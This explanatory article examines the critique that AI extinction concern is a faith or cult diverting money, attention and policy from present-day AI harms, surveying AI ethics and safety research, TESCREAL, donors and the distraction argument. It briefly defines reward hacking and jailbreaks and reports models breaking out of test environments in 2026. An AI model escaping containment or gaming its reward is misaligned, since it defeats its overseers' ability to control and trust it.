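# The charge that AI extinction concern is a cult that diverts resources from present-day harms

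## Two research communities and the word "cult"

Some people who build and study artificial intelligence think it may one day cause human extinction. Some scholars and advocates who study the harm AI already does, through biased decisions, exploited labor and surveillance, call that worry a cult or a faith. They also argue that talk of extinction takes money, attention and lawmakers' effort away from people whom AI systems are hurting today.

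The quarrel is mostly between two research communities, AI ethics and AI safety, which outsiders often cannot tell apart. The quantum computing expert Scott Aaronson, who took a year's leave in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI, said in a talk that November that he had until recently thought the two names meant nearly the same thing. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other", as Häggström relates in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). Häggström, a mathematician whose sympathies lie with AI safety, thinks the quip is exaggerated but holds more truth than he would like.

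### What the two fields study

AI ethics is research and advocacy centered on harms from AI systems in use, while AI safety centers on preventing severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. Racial disparity, facial recognition and the lack of any way to appeal an automated decision came up almost only in the ethics papers, while catastrophic risk and self-improving AI systems were largely confined to the safety papers. Both groups wrote about opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance.

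AI ethics developed from older scholarship on technology and society. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), the field grew faster once AI systems were in use and producing visible, documented harms. Since 2018 it has had two main conferences of its own, one on fairness, accountability and transparency and one on AI, ethics and society.

A typical problem in the field is bias in the text from which language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn to predict text. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) traces how that bias arises. Young people and people in developed countries are overrepresented on the internet, and the methods developers use to collect and filter web pages then favor people with dominant views over people at the margins. The resulting text contains more white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist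 opinion than the general population holds, and a model that learns from it can repeat and amplify that opinion. Collecting more text does not help, because the larger the dataset, the less anyone knows about what is in it. Bender and colleagues recommended that developers budget for curation and documentation from the start, and build no dataset larger than they can document.

Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, traces the worry behind AI safety to Norbert Wiener, a pioneer of cybernetics, who warned in 1960 that machines would come closer to dominance as they became more capable. The modern field starts with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky (Roytburg and Miller, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, 2025). Bostrom, a philosopher, argued that superhuman AI could turn out so well or so badly that making it safe had to come first. Yudkowsky argued that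 any superintelligence built with current methods will escape human control and kill everyone. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned such fears into an engineering agenda of five problems, including reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its makers wanted.

Another of the five is scalable oversight, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) explain in *What Is AI Safety?* Companies shape chatbots partly by having people rate their answers, which works because judging an answer is usually easier than writing one. It stops working when the model's knowledge exceeds the rater's. One proposed remedy is debate, in which the model defends its answer against challenges from a second system, often a copy of itself, and the human only has to judge who won. To test such a method, researchers can pick a subject in which the model's knowledge falls between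 the human supervisor's and an expert's. The supervisor tries to get good answers out of the model, and the expert grades them. Researchers cannot run this test when the model outdoes every expert, which is the case the field worries about most.

The word "safety" can cover both kinds of work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI should count as AI safety, including work on bias, privacy and surveillance. They concede that safety researchers often do not use the word that way. Another common distinction, between near-term and long-term problems, has become outdated. Häggström proposed dropping it in 2024 because many experts by then expected the dangerous systems within the decade.

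### Existential risk and its donors

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. The definition does not require deaths, so it would include a dictatorship that used AI and surveillance to fix its ideology in place forever.

Much of the early money for AI safety came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour. Its best-known early cause was mosquito nets to prevent malaria. The movement came to AI through longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. The reasoning is partly arithmetic. If a trillion people may yet be born, a project that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million saves, on average, a million lives, which few charities can match.

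MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism*, a critical profile from 2022, defines longtermism less kindly, as the belief that "unlikely but existential threats" are humanity's most pressing problems. Much of the later dispute is about whether these threats are unlikely. Someone who sees a one in ten chance of extinction within ten years can justify worrying about it without counting the trillions of people who might be born later.

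The same profile lists the donors. Open Philanthropy, which Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, founded and mostly funded, had by then directed $260 million to risks from advanced AI. Jaan Tallinn, one of Skype's founding engineers, and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, gave to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early safety group in Berkeley. Cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried set up a fund that paid for AI work and other longtermist causes until his exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. AI companies now also employ safety researchers.

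Universities and technology companies employ many AI ethics researchers. Timnit Gebru, joint first author of *Stochastic Parrots*, went from Microsoft's research arm to Google, where she helped build an ethics team of about twelve people. In 2020 she complained that researchers needed more choices than the Pentagon's research agency and corporations. Both fields have been partly funded by the industry they warn about.

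### From 2020 to 2026

Gebru and her three co-authors submitted *Stochastic Parrots* to a conference in October 2020, according to an essay of the same name by Sánchez García and Gasser. Large language models were by then central to Google's business. In an interview that December with MIT Technology Review, Gebru said managers had told her to retract the paper or remove the authors' names. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, objected in an email that the paper had missed relevant literature. Gebru's employment ended on December 2. She and the magazine said she was fired, but Google said she resigned. Within two weeks, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against "unprecedented research censorship". The paper was published the following March. Gebru founded an independent research institute and became one of the sharpest critics of extinction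 concern, which she and the philosopher Émile Torres trace to a group of ideologies they call TESCREAL.

Extinction warnings reached the general public in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT did. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak. The request was narrower than much of the coverage suggested. It did not cover AI research in general or products already on the market, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

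A second document, one sentence long, followed on May 30. According to Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), it said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honored scientists in the field, and the heads of two companies that build the technology, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Häggström observes that complaints about distraction surged after these two texts, including an editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today.

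The warnings returned to the headlines in September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed over the summer that their models broke out of test environments. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The Associated Press reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight (*Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). Skeptics have often seen such warnings from AI companies as a way to make their products look all-powerful. Coxon anticipated this objection and said his warning was not a "marketing stunt".

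Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected the replies from inside the industry. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend (alignment science), put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. Hinton told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate. Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Several executives endorsed slowing development, which, according to the Associated Press's *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026), intensified the argument over whether the scenarios are plausible.

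### What "cult" can allege

A critic who calls this concern a cult or a faith may mean any of three things, and a reply to one may not answer the others.

The critic may mean that people believe in the danger without evidence. We can test that charge by examining their reasons. Häggström lays out the basic case in three claims: it is possible to build a machine far better than humans at whatever it takes to gain control of the world, people may do so fairly soon, and the machine may put its goals ahead of human welfare unless people take great care over what those goals are. A reader can reject any of these claims, but unlike articles of faith, they are open to argument. That does not settle how much evidence supports them.

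Or the critic may mean that the believers form a closed and controlling group, which is a charge about conduct. Some people close to the movement partly support it. Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told MIT Technology Review in 2022 that a few key funders select for ideas they already like, consciously or not, and that "you have to speak that language" to rise. Bo and colleagues cite similar criticism that AI safety's ties to effective altruism encourage uniform views and exclude outsiders. Safety researchers also publish much of their newest work as preprints and blog posts, without formal peer review. These practices still fall short of control. Kemp could criticize the funders in print while working in the field, and the Centre for Effective Altruism ran a contest that year inviting critiques of the movement. Even if the charge is true, it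 does not settle whether the danger is real, because a closed group can still be right.

The last possibility is that the concern is a story of doom and salvation. Wang describes a community that believes one technology could bring unimaginable benefits or end humanity, and that technical work on alignment will decide which. This clearly resembles religious accounts of the last days, but the resemblance is weak evidence about the risk, since warnings about nuclear war follow much the same pattern.

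Scholars of religion often avoid the word "cult" because in everyday use people condemn a group with it before describing the group. Many of these scholars prefer "new religious movement". "Faith" is a milder word that implies a belief lacks evidence, but not that anyone is being controlled.

Many AI ethics researchers never use either label, and most do not take up the dispute in their papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 75% of the ethics papers never refer to AI safety. Only 1.48%, about 26 papers, reject its framing outright, while 0.34% of safety papers do the same to ethics. A language model sorted the papers, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the rare cases by hand. The true level of hostility may well be higher, because conference papers are probably more polite than other venues and people who say "cult" tend to say it in interviews and on social media.

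Many safety researchers also work on present-day harms, such as sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and jailbreaks, the tricks by which users get a chatbot to break its rules. Roytburg and Miller looked at 4,564 authors with two or more relevant papers at twelve major conferences. Most collaborate within their own field, but 51% had work that touched both safety and ethics, while 27% had written only on safety and 22% only on ethics. A single paper with one keyword from each field's list was enough to put an author in the mixed group.

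## Why critics describe extinction concern as a faith

The best-known argument that concern about extinction is a kind of faith comes from a 2024 paper by Gebru and Torres in the journal First Monday. They wanted to explain why so many companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can). They argue that the builders, and many of the people who warn about the danger, inherited a set of beliefs about transcending humanity that goes back to the eugenics movement of the twentieth century.

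Torres had been a longtermist for years before turning against the movement, while Gebru encountered it from outside. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a 2023 public conversation between the two, she recalled someone explaining to her, more than ten years earlier, why AI was the most important thing to work on. The argument applied the longtermist arithmetic about future people to a minuscule chance that a superintelligent machine would want to wipe everyone out. She found this ridiculous, but the people who believed it were then on the fringe of the field and she could avoid them. By 2023, she said, they were at the forefront of the field's funding and were keeping her from doing her job.

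### Seven ideologies in one acronym

TESCREAL began as shorthand. Each time Gebru and Torres named an influential person in their draft, they had to explain which other movements that person belonged to, and the explanations were swamping the argument. The letters stand for:

- Transhumanism: the belief that people should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds radically, perhaps until they are no longer human.
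- Extropianism: the first organized transhumanist movement, which formed in the early 1990s around Max More's Extropy Institute.
- Singularitarianism: a variant that centers on the "singularity", the moment when an AI starts improving itself and quickly leaves human intelligence far behind.
- Cosmism: a grander variant whose followers want to settle space and re-engineer the universe itself. Its leading modern advocate, Ben Goertzel, also helped popularize the term AGI.
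- Rationalism: a community that grew up around Yudkowsky and tries to work out how people can reason better.
- Effective altruism: the movement that paid for much of the early work on AI safety.
- Longtermism: the concern for the far future that, in Torres's account, ties the rest together.

Torres's first example of the overlap is Bostrom, a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s, expects a singularity, was close to Goertzel and helped found longtermism. His Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford shared offices for years with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Torres also notes that Bostrom first defined existential risk in transhumanist terms and a year later widened the definition to include utilitarian ones (utilitarians judge actions by the total good they produce). Gebru's example of funding was Anthropic, which had received hundreds of millions of dollars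 from effective altruists.

These links are good evidence that the seven movements share people, premises and patrons, but weaker evidence of what any one person believes. Bostrom is connected to most of the movements, but working alongside him or taking a grant from a donor who admires him does not make someone a Cosmist.

Gebru's main interest was eugenics. According to Torres, first-wave eugenicists tried to change the population over generations by getting people with "desirable" traits to have more children and everyone else to have fewer. From the 1970s, genetic engineering raised the possibility of altering people directly. Transhumanism began with first-wave eugenicists who asked why anyone should stop at the best possible human beings when they might create something superior, and its followers took up the newer methods in the late 1980s. Gebru and Torres argue that the old racism,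 ableism and classism remain widespread among the people building AGI. They say the resulting systems harm marginalized groups and concentrate power, while the builders use words like "safety" to avoid accountability. They urge researchers to give up on a system that is supposed to know everything and to work on defined tasks, for which safety protocols can be developed.

The ancestry is better evidence about the builders' values than about the danger. If the people planning humanity's future hold ugly views about who is fit to live in it, that is a good reason to keep them from planning it. But a machine that escaped human control would be just as dangerous no matter who first predicted it. Torres also offers evidence about living people, such as leading longtermists who approvingly cite Charles Murray, a writer on race and intelligence whom Torres calls a racist. Those examples count against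 the people who cited him, but because they are among the worst cases, they don't show how common such views are among the thousands of people who now work on AI safety.

### One paradise, two forecasts

Critics compare extinction concern to a religion mostly because of what its believers hope for. Torres has called TESCREAL "a new, secular religion, in which 'heaven' is something we create ourselves". Brennan quotes this line in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* to dispute it. Torres says that a group of twentieth-century atheists missed the purpose and hope that traditional religion gives, and created a replacement based on technology. On this account, its followers expect to become digital beings, live forever and spread through space.

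In this account, AGI leads either to paradise or to extinction. Torres told Truthdig that the movement has two schools. Accelerationists want AI developed faster and with few legal limits. "Doomers", a usually hostile name, think AI may well cause human extinction, and Torres considers Yudkowsky the best example. In Torres's view, both schools imagine the same paradise and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone on the way there. DAIR, Gebru's institute, presents the paper *The TESCREAL Bundle* on a page that repeats Torres's verdict that the futures envisioned by effective altruists and by one accelerationist movement are "more or less identical".

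Emily Bender, the linguist who wrote *Stochastic Parrots* with Gebru, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at Gebru's institute, reach a similar conclusion with less intellectual history. In their book *The AI Con* (2025), they argue that doomers and "boosters", the people who promote AI, share a belief that AI's development is inevitable and that the result will be autonomous, powerful and, if people handle it well, beneficial. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026), a newsletter published after Coxon's resignation, repeats the passage and describes a subculture in the industry that "fervently believes they are building a machine god, possibly a malevolent one".

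Bender and Hanna call this belief rather than knowledge because they consider the evidence for the doomers' scenarios thin or nonexistent. Bender's view rests partly on her doubts about how AI would become so capable. In *Taking on the AI Con*, an interview with Hendrix (2025), she said people imagine that with enough text, training time and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a pile of linear algebra "combusts into consciousness" and becomes smarter than people. She does not accept that "smarter than people" describes a sensible scale. She also called the hope that AI will solve climate change magical thinking, because the obstacles are political and social and calculation cannot remove them. Neither she nor Hanna changed her mind after AI models got out of their test environments in the summer of 2026. In their newsletter, they recommend an article that they say dispels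 the idea that OpenAI's models "escaped containment".

Two papers from August 2025 give the "same coin" thesis some scholarly support. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes a group of experts it calls transformationalists, who publicly disagree about when and how AGI will come and whether it will be good or bad. But they all believe it is coming soon, and they share assumptions about the direction of history that the paper traces to the Singularitarians. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that stories of salvation and apocalypse together make AGI look urgent and unavoidable, whether or not anyone can build it.

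The word "inevitable" is the weak point in this argument. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research, which would make little sense if he thought AI was unstoppable. Bender and Hanna also write that nearly all doomers think AI development is a net good. That fits Musk and Altman, who have warned about AI while building it, but it doesn't fit the people who want to ban superintelligence very well. The two camps do share the premise that machines far more capable than people are possible, perhaps soon. Opponents of a technology often share such a premise with its supporters, and this doesn't make them boosters. For example, supporters and opponents of nuclear power both believe that splitting atoms releases an enormous amount of energy.

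### Whom the critics accuse

Critics call extinction concern both a faith, which implies that its followers are sincere, and a con, which implies that they are not. They direct the two charges at different people.

*The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, a Religion News Service essay by the University of Chicago religion scholar Russell Johnson, quotes Bender and Hanna's view that some signatories of the public warnings are genuinely worried. They say others are running a con, using the supposed danger to advertise how powerful their systems are. According to Bender and Hanna, Musk and Altman do this to attract investment, and Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety research group, is after research funding.

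Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and science writer, makes no such exception, because he judges the outlook by its effects. He calls it "the ideology of technological salvation". In an Atlantic article that Johnson quotes, he wrote that people who predict destruction by superintelligence "serve the same interests" as people who expect it to solve every problem. He thinks many of them are grifters but that the honest ones help the industry too. In his view, even *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue against building superintelligence, feeds a fantasy of salvation.

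Johnson argues that a warning about AI can work as an advertisement for it, much as some anti-war films end up making war look noble. He describes a Super Bowl commercial in which Amazon's Alexa+ kills the actor Chris Hemsworth several times. He also sees a religious pattern in the "if" that comes with most of these warnings. Prophets say that some people will be spared if they repent, and AI researchers say humanity will be spared if they solve alignment, so the fear ends up justifying more work on AI. Some companies do give this reasoning. The commercial is poor evidence, though, because Amazon was making fun of the fear to sell a product, and a viewer who took the fear seriously would be unlikely to buy it.

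In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Becker also puts some of the blame on the powerful people who listen to the believers. Reviewing the book for Lawfare, the political scientist Henry Farrell compared AGI's believers with the Renaissance alchemists who persuaded the Holy Roman Emperor Rudolf II to squander his realm's money on a search for the Philosopher's Stone. AGI's believers promise eternal life, the raising of the dead and a universe remade in humanity's image. Farrell wrote that these ideas would be a curiosity if they were not changing how policymakers understand national security.

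Nathalie Maréchal (2026), a policy director at a Northeastern University institute on the internet and democracy, writes in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* of "billionaire believers in the cult of AI" and says that the big technology companies are in thrall to it. She says its believers think AGI will solve all of humanity's problems, so building it as fast as possible is a moral duty, and that the resulting beings may have the same moral standing as people. They expect to upload their minds, merge with the machines and become "posthumans", who will succeed our species. She argues that the cult aims to automate away human labor and autonomy and replace democracy with rule by oligarchs. Until 2025 she thought this too absurd to debate, but she changed her mind because "the kooks are now in power".

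Musk is her main example. She opens with SpaceX's stock market debut in June 2026, which the company sold to investors largely on the promise of AGI and which briefly made him the world's first trillionaire. Hardly any of the creed she describes is fear of extinction, and a person who dreads superintelligence and wants it banned rejects most of it. Her essay addresses worried researchers mainly through the term TESCREAL, which covers effective altruism and longtermism, among other movements. She has also criticized them more directly. In the spring of 2026 she joined Bender and Hanna's podcast to discuss a panel on AI's existential threat that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted. The hosts advertised the episode as covering Sanders's "descent into doomerism".

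Maréchal means the word seriously enough that she made her case on a podcast about cults, in the November episode of Let's Talk About Sects, *Engineering Dystopia*. But strange beliefs and rich believers do not make a cult in the ordinary sense, which also involves control over members. Her essay is most persuasive as an account of what some very powerful men want, and is much less informative about a safety researcher who worries that those men will succeed.

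The strongest terms in interviews with Gebru sometimes come from the interviewer. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), an episode of the *Nerd Reich* podcast, the host, Gil Durán, introduces the conversation as about the "cult-like behavior of tech CEOs". He later jokes about early investors in a "Harry Potter sex cult in Berkeley", apparently meaning the rationalists, since Yudkowsky wrote a long Harry Potter fan fiction. Gebru herself speaks of "machine gods" that do not exist. She interprets the billionaires' warnings as a coded message that the machine will bring utopia if they, "the vanguards of humanity", control it, and the apocalypse if anyone else does.

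In that conversation she criticized donors and company owners, naming Musk, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as men who have invested in AI for as long as they have claimed to fear it. She said that in 2015 she asked Musk why he worried about AI when climate change was the real existential risk, and he answered that climate change would not kill every human but AI could. A month before the podcast, on Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she had accused Musk, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of marketing unreliable products as "all-knowing". She may well be right about the marketing, but it does not explain why many academics with nothing to sell signed the same warnings.

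Religious language about AI has spread well beyond these authors, and the people who use it do not all mean the same thing. Torres (2026), in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, announced plans for an institute to oppose the ideologies behind the effort to build a "Digital God". The Catholic magazine Crisis also took up the acronym in Sammons (2026), *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley’s New Faith*, which calls the movement a new religion and "an ape of Catholicism". Sammons presumably objects that the religion is false, whereas Torres objects to its being a religion at all. Solnit (2026), in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, writes of "worshippers of machines" but also compares Coxon's warning to someone pulling a fire alarm, so one can evidently think that the builders worship their machines and still take the danger seriously.

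### How AI safety built its community

Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how members of the AI safety community find each other and produce what they regard as knowledge. The researchers call the group an "epistemic community", one with clearly defined shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They found that its founding ideas came from effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk.

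In their account, four activities hold the community together: career advice and online forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who wants to work ethically. She joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and finds forums where people debate how AI will shape the future. The discussions persuade her to make a career of reducing AI risk, so she takes a job building large language models at a technology company and spends her evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. Eventually she notices that this one community has informed most of the big decisions in her life, and that it is also shaping how companies, journalists and governments think about AI.

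The community's activities reinforce one another. The forums that recruit newcomers also circulate research, and its readers go on to jobs in industry, universities and policy organizations, where they spread the community's ideas. Bankman-Fried's money widened the community's reach, and the community continued after his fund ended.

This supports much of what critics say. Effective altruism, longtermism and AI safety share ideas and people, a few rich donors helped them grow, and their members gained influence over policy within a few years. Ahmed and colleagues also describe a culture that fuses moral convictions with claims to knowledge, which is close to what critics mean by a faith. A student who enters the field through a group devoted to preventing catastrophe will probably hear more arguments for the danger than against it.

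Ahmed and colleagues studied how the AI safety community sustains itself, so their study does not show whether the community's forecasts are wrong or its members are insincere. It does not support the eugenics thesis either. They deliberately left out AI ethics, which has its own conferences, shared values and well-known figures. Cancer researchers also have career advisers and prizes. Without a second community for comparison, readers cannot tell whether AI safety is unusually closed or just young and well funded.

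### The dispute over the acronym

The main objection to the TESCREAL label is that it groups together people who disagree. Brennan cites two of its supposed members. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen believes AI will be the most beneficial invention in history and that people who delay it have the blood of the poor and the sick on their hands. Because the label covers both men, readers can learn very little from it about what either wants the law to do.

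Brennan does think the concept is useful for outsiders. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that descendants of humanity can and should spread across the stars. Republicans and Democrats likewise both take elections and free speech for granted, and a medieval peasant would need to learn about liberal democracy before their disagreements made sense. But Brennan thinks it is a mistake to assume that everyone taking part in a conversation believes all of its premises. For example, an effective altruist may worry about AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman.

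Torres replied in an FAQ about the term, denying ever having claimed that everyone who identifies with one of the letters is a TESCREAList. Effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animal welfare, for instance, do not count. Globaia, which published a simplified guide to the paper, adds that many people who work on AI are unaware of how close they are to these ideologies, and that the paper's claim concerns the ideologies driving the race to AGI. At least one person, Andreessen, has accepted the label, although he may have been joking. His Twitter profile described him as a "TESCREAList" for a while, according to *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Torres, 2023).

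The reply is reasonable, but it makes the label less useful against any particular person. If worrying about AI is not enough to make someone a TESCREAList, a critic has to show that the person also holds the other beliefs. Not every author in this literature does this. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* lists Hinton with Bostrom and Yudkowsky among "cyberlibertarians" who warn of extinction, but Hinton's publicly stated fear of AI does not make him a libertarian.

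Members of the accused movements have used the same method against their critics. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the critics' talk of end-times religion to theological and ideological debates of the early and mid-twentieth century, a narrower tradition than the one Gebru and Torres claim for themselves. The history is interesting, but it is a poor rebuttal because critics can borrow from theologians and still be right. Likewise, descent from eugenicists would not by itself make transhumanists wrong about AI.

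The comparison to religion mostly doesn't bother Brennan. Atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and if working together toward a better world makes a community a religion, Brennan is in favor of religion. Brennan cares more about addressing the argument Gebru found ridiculous, that a minuscule chance of extinction outweighs everything else. Philosophers in these movements debate such arguments, but they generally treat them as paradoxes to escape. The people who have reorganized their lives around AI mostly think the danger is large and near, so in Brennan's view they disagree with Torres almost entirely about facts rather than philosophy.

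## From the charge of faith to a claim about diverted resources

A groundless belief need not harm anyone else, so critics of extinction concern usually add that this one does. In May 2023, soon after Hinton began warning the public about AI, the Oxford professors Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) urged readers to recognize "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to focus on today's problems instead. This advice assumes that attention now spent on the future would go to the present if people stopped worrying about extinction.

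That may be true, but it is a separate claim and needs its own evidence. The distraction argument has four steps:

1. Money, public attention and lawmakers' time are limited.
2. Existential risk takes up a share of them.
3. Much of that share would otherwise go to present-day harms.
4. It would do more good there.

Few people dispute the first two. The third depends on the substitution rate, the share of a resource spent on existential risk that would otherwise have gone to present-day harms. Suppose a foundation gives $10 million to AI safety. At a substitution rate of 60%, work on present-day harms loses $6 million. At 2%, it loses $200,000, and the rest comes out of other things the foundation might have done with the money.

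The charge of faith helps only with the last step. Say that a dollar does *p* units of good when someone spends it on present-day harms, *e* units on existential risk, and *o* units on the donor's other options. If the substitution rate is *s*, then persuading the donor to take one dollar away from existential risk gains

*s* × *p* + (1 − *s*) × *o* − *e*.

Calling the concern a faith implies that *e* is close to zero, because there would be no real danger for the money to reduce. But *s* depends on what this donor would otherwise have funded, whether or not the danger is real. A foundation could waste every dollar it spends on AI safety and still never have considered a grant for research on bias. Worry about a real danger could also take money from people who study facial recognition.

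Some evidence suggests that if effective altruists did not fund work on AI extinction risk, they would fund causes other than AI ethics. In *AI and the falling sky* (Journal of Medical Ethics, 2024), Jecker, Atuire and colleagues note that the philosopher William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, concedes that his view favors moving resources from present concerns such as global poverty toward preventing existential risk. They also quote the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, who asked why anyone would buy malaria nets "when there's a robot apocalypse to halt". If she is right about the movement's logic, malaria charities are the most likely to lose funding.

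Attention may work differently from philanthropy. If an editor plans to run only one story about AI this week, an article about extinction may well replace one about hiring software. The substitution rate could therefore be high for newspaper space and low for philanthropy.

### The harms that critics say are neglected

Jecker and colleagues list five kinds of harm that AI already does: biased decisions, false statements that chatbots present as fact, the displacement of creative work, misinformation and threats to privacy. As an example of bias in medicine, they cite a preliminary study in which GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations depending on the patient's race, ethnicity or gender. The study's researchers called for bias checks before hospitals use such tools. Newer models have replaced GPT-4, so the study is better evidence that this kind of harm happens than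 of how common it is today.

The best-known labor case comes from Kenya. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that workers there, employed by the outsourcing company Sama, took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for labeling text for OpenAI. Some of the text described child sexual abuse, murder and torture in detail, and the work was hard on the people who did it. OpenAI wanted the labels to train a filter that would keep such material out of ChatGPT.

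For surveillance, a standard example is Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police arrested in front of his family in January 2020. Facial recognition software had matched his driver's license photo to a blurry security camera image of a shoplifter. He spent about 30 hours in custody for a theft he did not commit. In a 2024 settlement, the city paid him $300,000 and its police agreed to stop arresting people based only on a facial recognition match.

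These cases are the best support for the claim that resources would do more good if spent on present-day harms. The victims can be identified, the causes are known, and some of the remedies are cheap. Detroit's new rule cost very little compared with a research program on superintelligence. This argument doesn't require calling anyone a cultist. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recommends that policymakers and researchers spend most of their time on more urgent risks while resources are scarce, but it also calls it crucial for policymakers to understand the existential threat.

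### Money

The best-known version of the argument about money is Gebru's essay *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*. Wired published it on November 30, 2022, a few weeks after Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed and on the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. Gebru wrote that journalists had covered effective altruism's ties to the crypto scandal but paid less attention to its growing influence on AI research.

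Gebru's main figure is the $704 million that Anthropic had raised, most of it from the effective altruist billionaires Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. She also cited the $1 billion that a group including Musk and Thiel committed in 2015 to OpenAI, which promised AI that "benefits all of humanity". Smaller sums reached researchers at the start of their careers. Effective altruists paid for recruitment on major college campuses and taught AI safety courses at universities such as Stanford, and the movement's career advice center ranked AI safety research and AI governance as its top two careers. Bankman-Fried's fund was the advertised sponsor of a safety workshop at one of the largest machine learning conferences, which offered $100,000 in best paper awards, a larger prize than Gebru had seen in any academic discipline.

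She concluded that "research priorities follow the funding". In an interview with The Markup, she described researchers who uncover the harms of AI as "extremely under-resourced".

The $704 million is weak evidence of diversion because it was an investment in a company. Investors who had passed on Anthropic would probably have bought a stake in something else, and a group that documents wrongful arrests doesn't sell shares. The prizes and campus grants are better evidence, since a graduate student who spends five years on scalable oversight can't spend them on biased loan decisions. But we would still need to know how many of those students had been considering work on bias.

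Gebru also argued that safety money had paid for present-day harms. OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020 as part of its quest for beneficial AI. Other companies then raced to build larger models, which produced the hateful text and disinformation that *Stochastic Parrots* had warned about. The race spread to image generators. OpenAI had barred users from sharing realistic generated faces on social media, but it dropped the rule after newer startups such as Stability AI called such measures "paternalistic". If this history is right, the donors hurt people even if none of their money would otherwise have gone to AI ethics.

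This is the stronger half of Gebru's essay, and people who fear extinction can accept most of it. Coxon, for example, resigned because he thought two companies founded in the name of safety were racing toward disaster. But the argument is a criticism of funding for building large models, and it has little bearing on funding for people who want to stop them. Gebru's example of Galactica also doesn't fit, because the model belonged to Meta, which had not set out to protect the world from AI. Meta withdrew the public demo after three days because the model generated racist and dangerous articles.

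Her alternative was Te Hiku Media, which built language technology to revive te reo Māori and licensed its data so that Māori would benefit first. She has since put more of the blame on companies. In a Scientific American interview, Satyanarayana's *Timnit Gebru* (2026), she criticized a "corporate-driven agenda" that treats data and chips as unlimited. By that account, AI ethics is losing researchers and money mainly to the commercial race for bigger models, which would continue even if nobody worried about extinction.

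### Attention and lawmakers' time

A *Nature* editorial of June 2023 is probably the most prominent statement of the argument that concern about extinction diverts attention from present-day harms. It told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) quotes its conclusion, which calls "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and asks for serious discussion of "actual risks". That contrast implies the charge of faith, because it treats extinction as a risk that is not actual and so not worth anyone's time. A week later the Washington Post quoted critics who said the claims about extinction sounded "closer to a religion than research".

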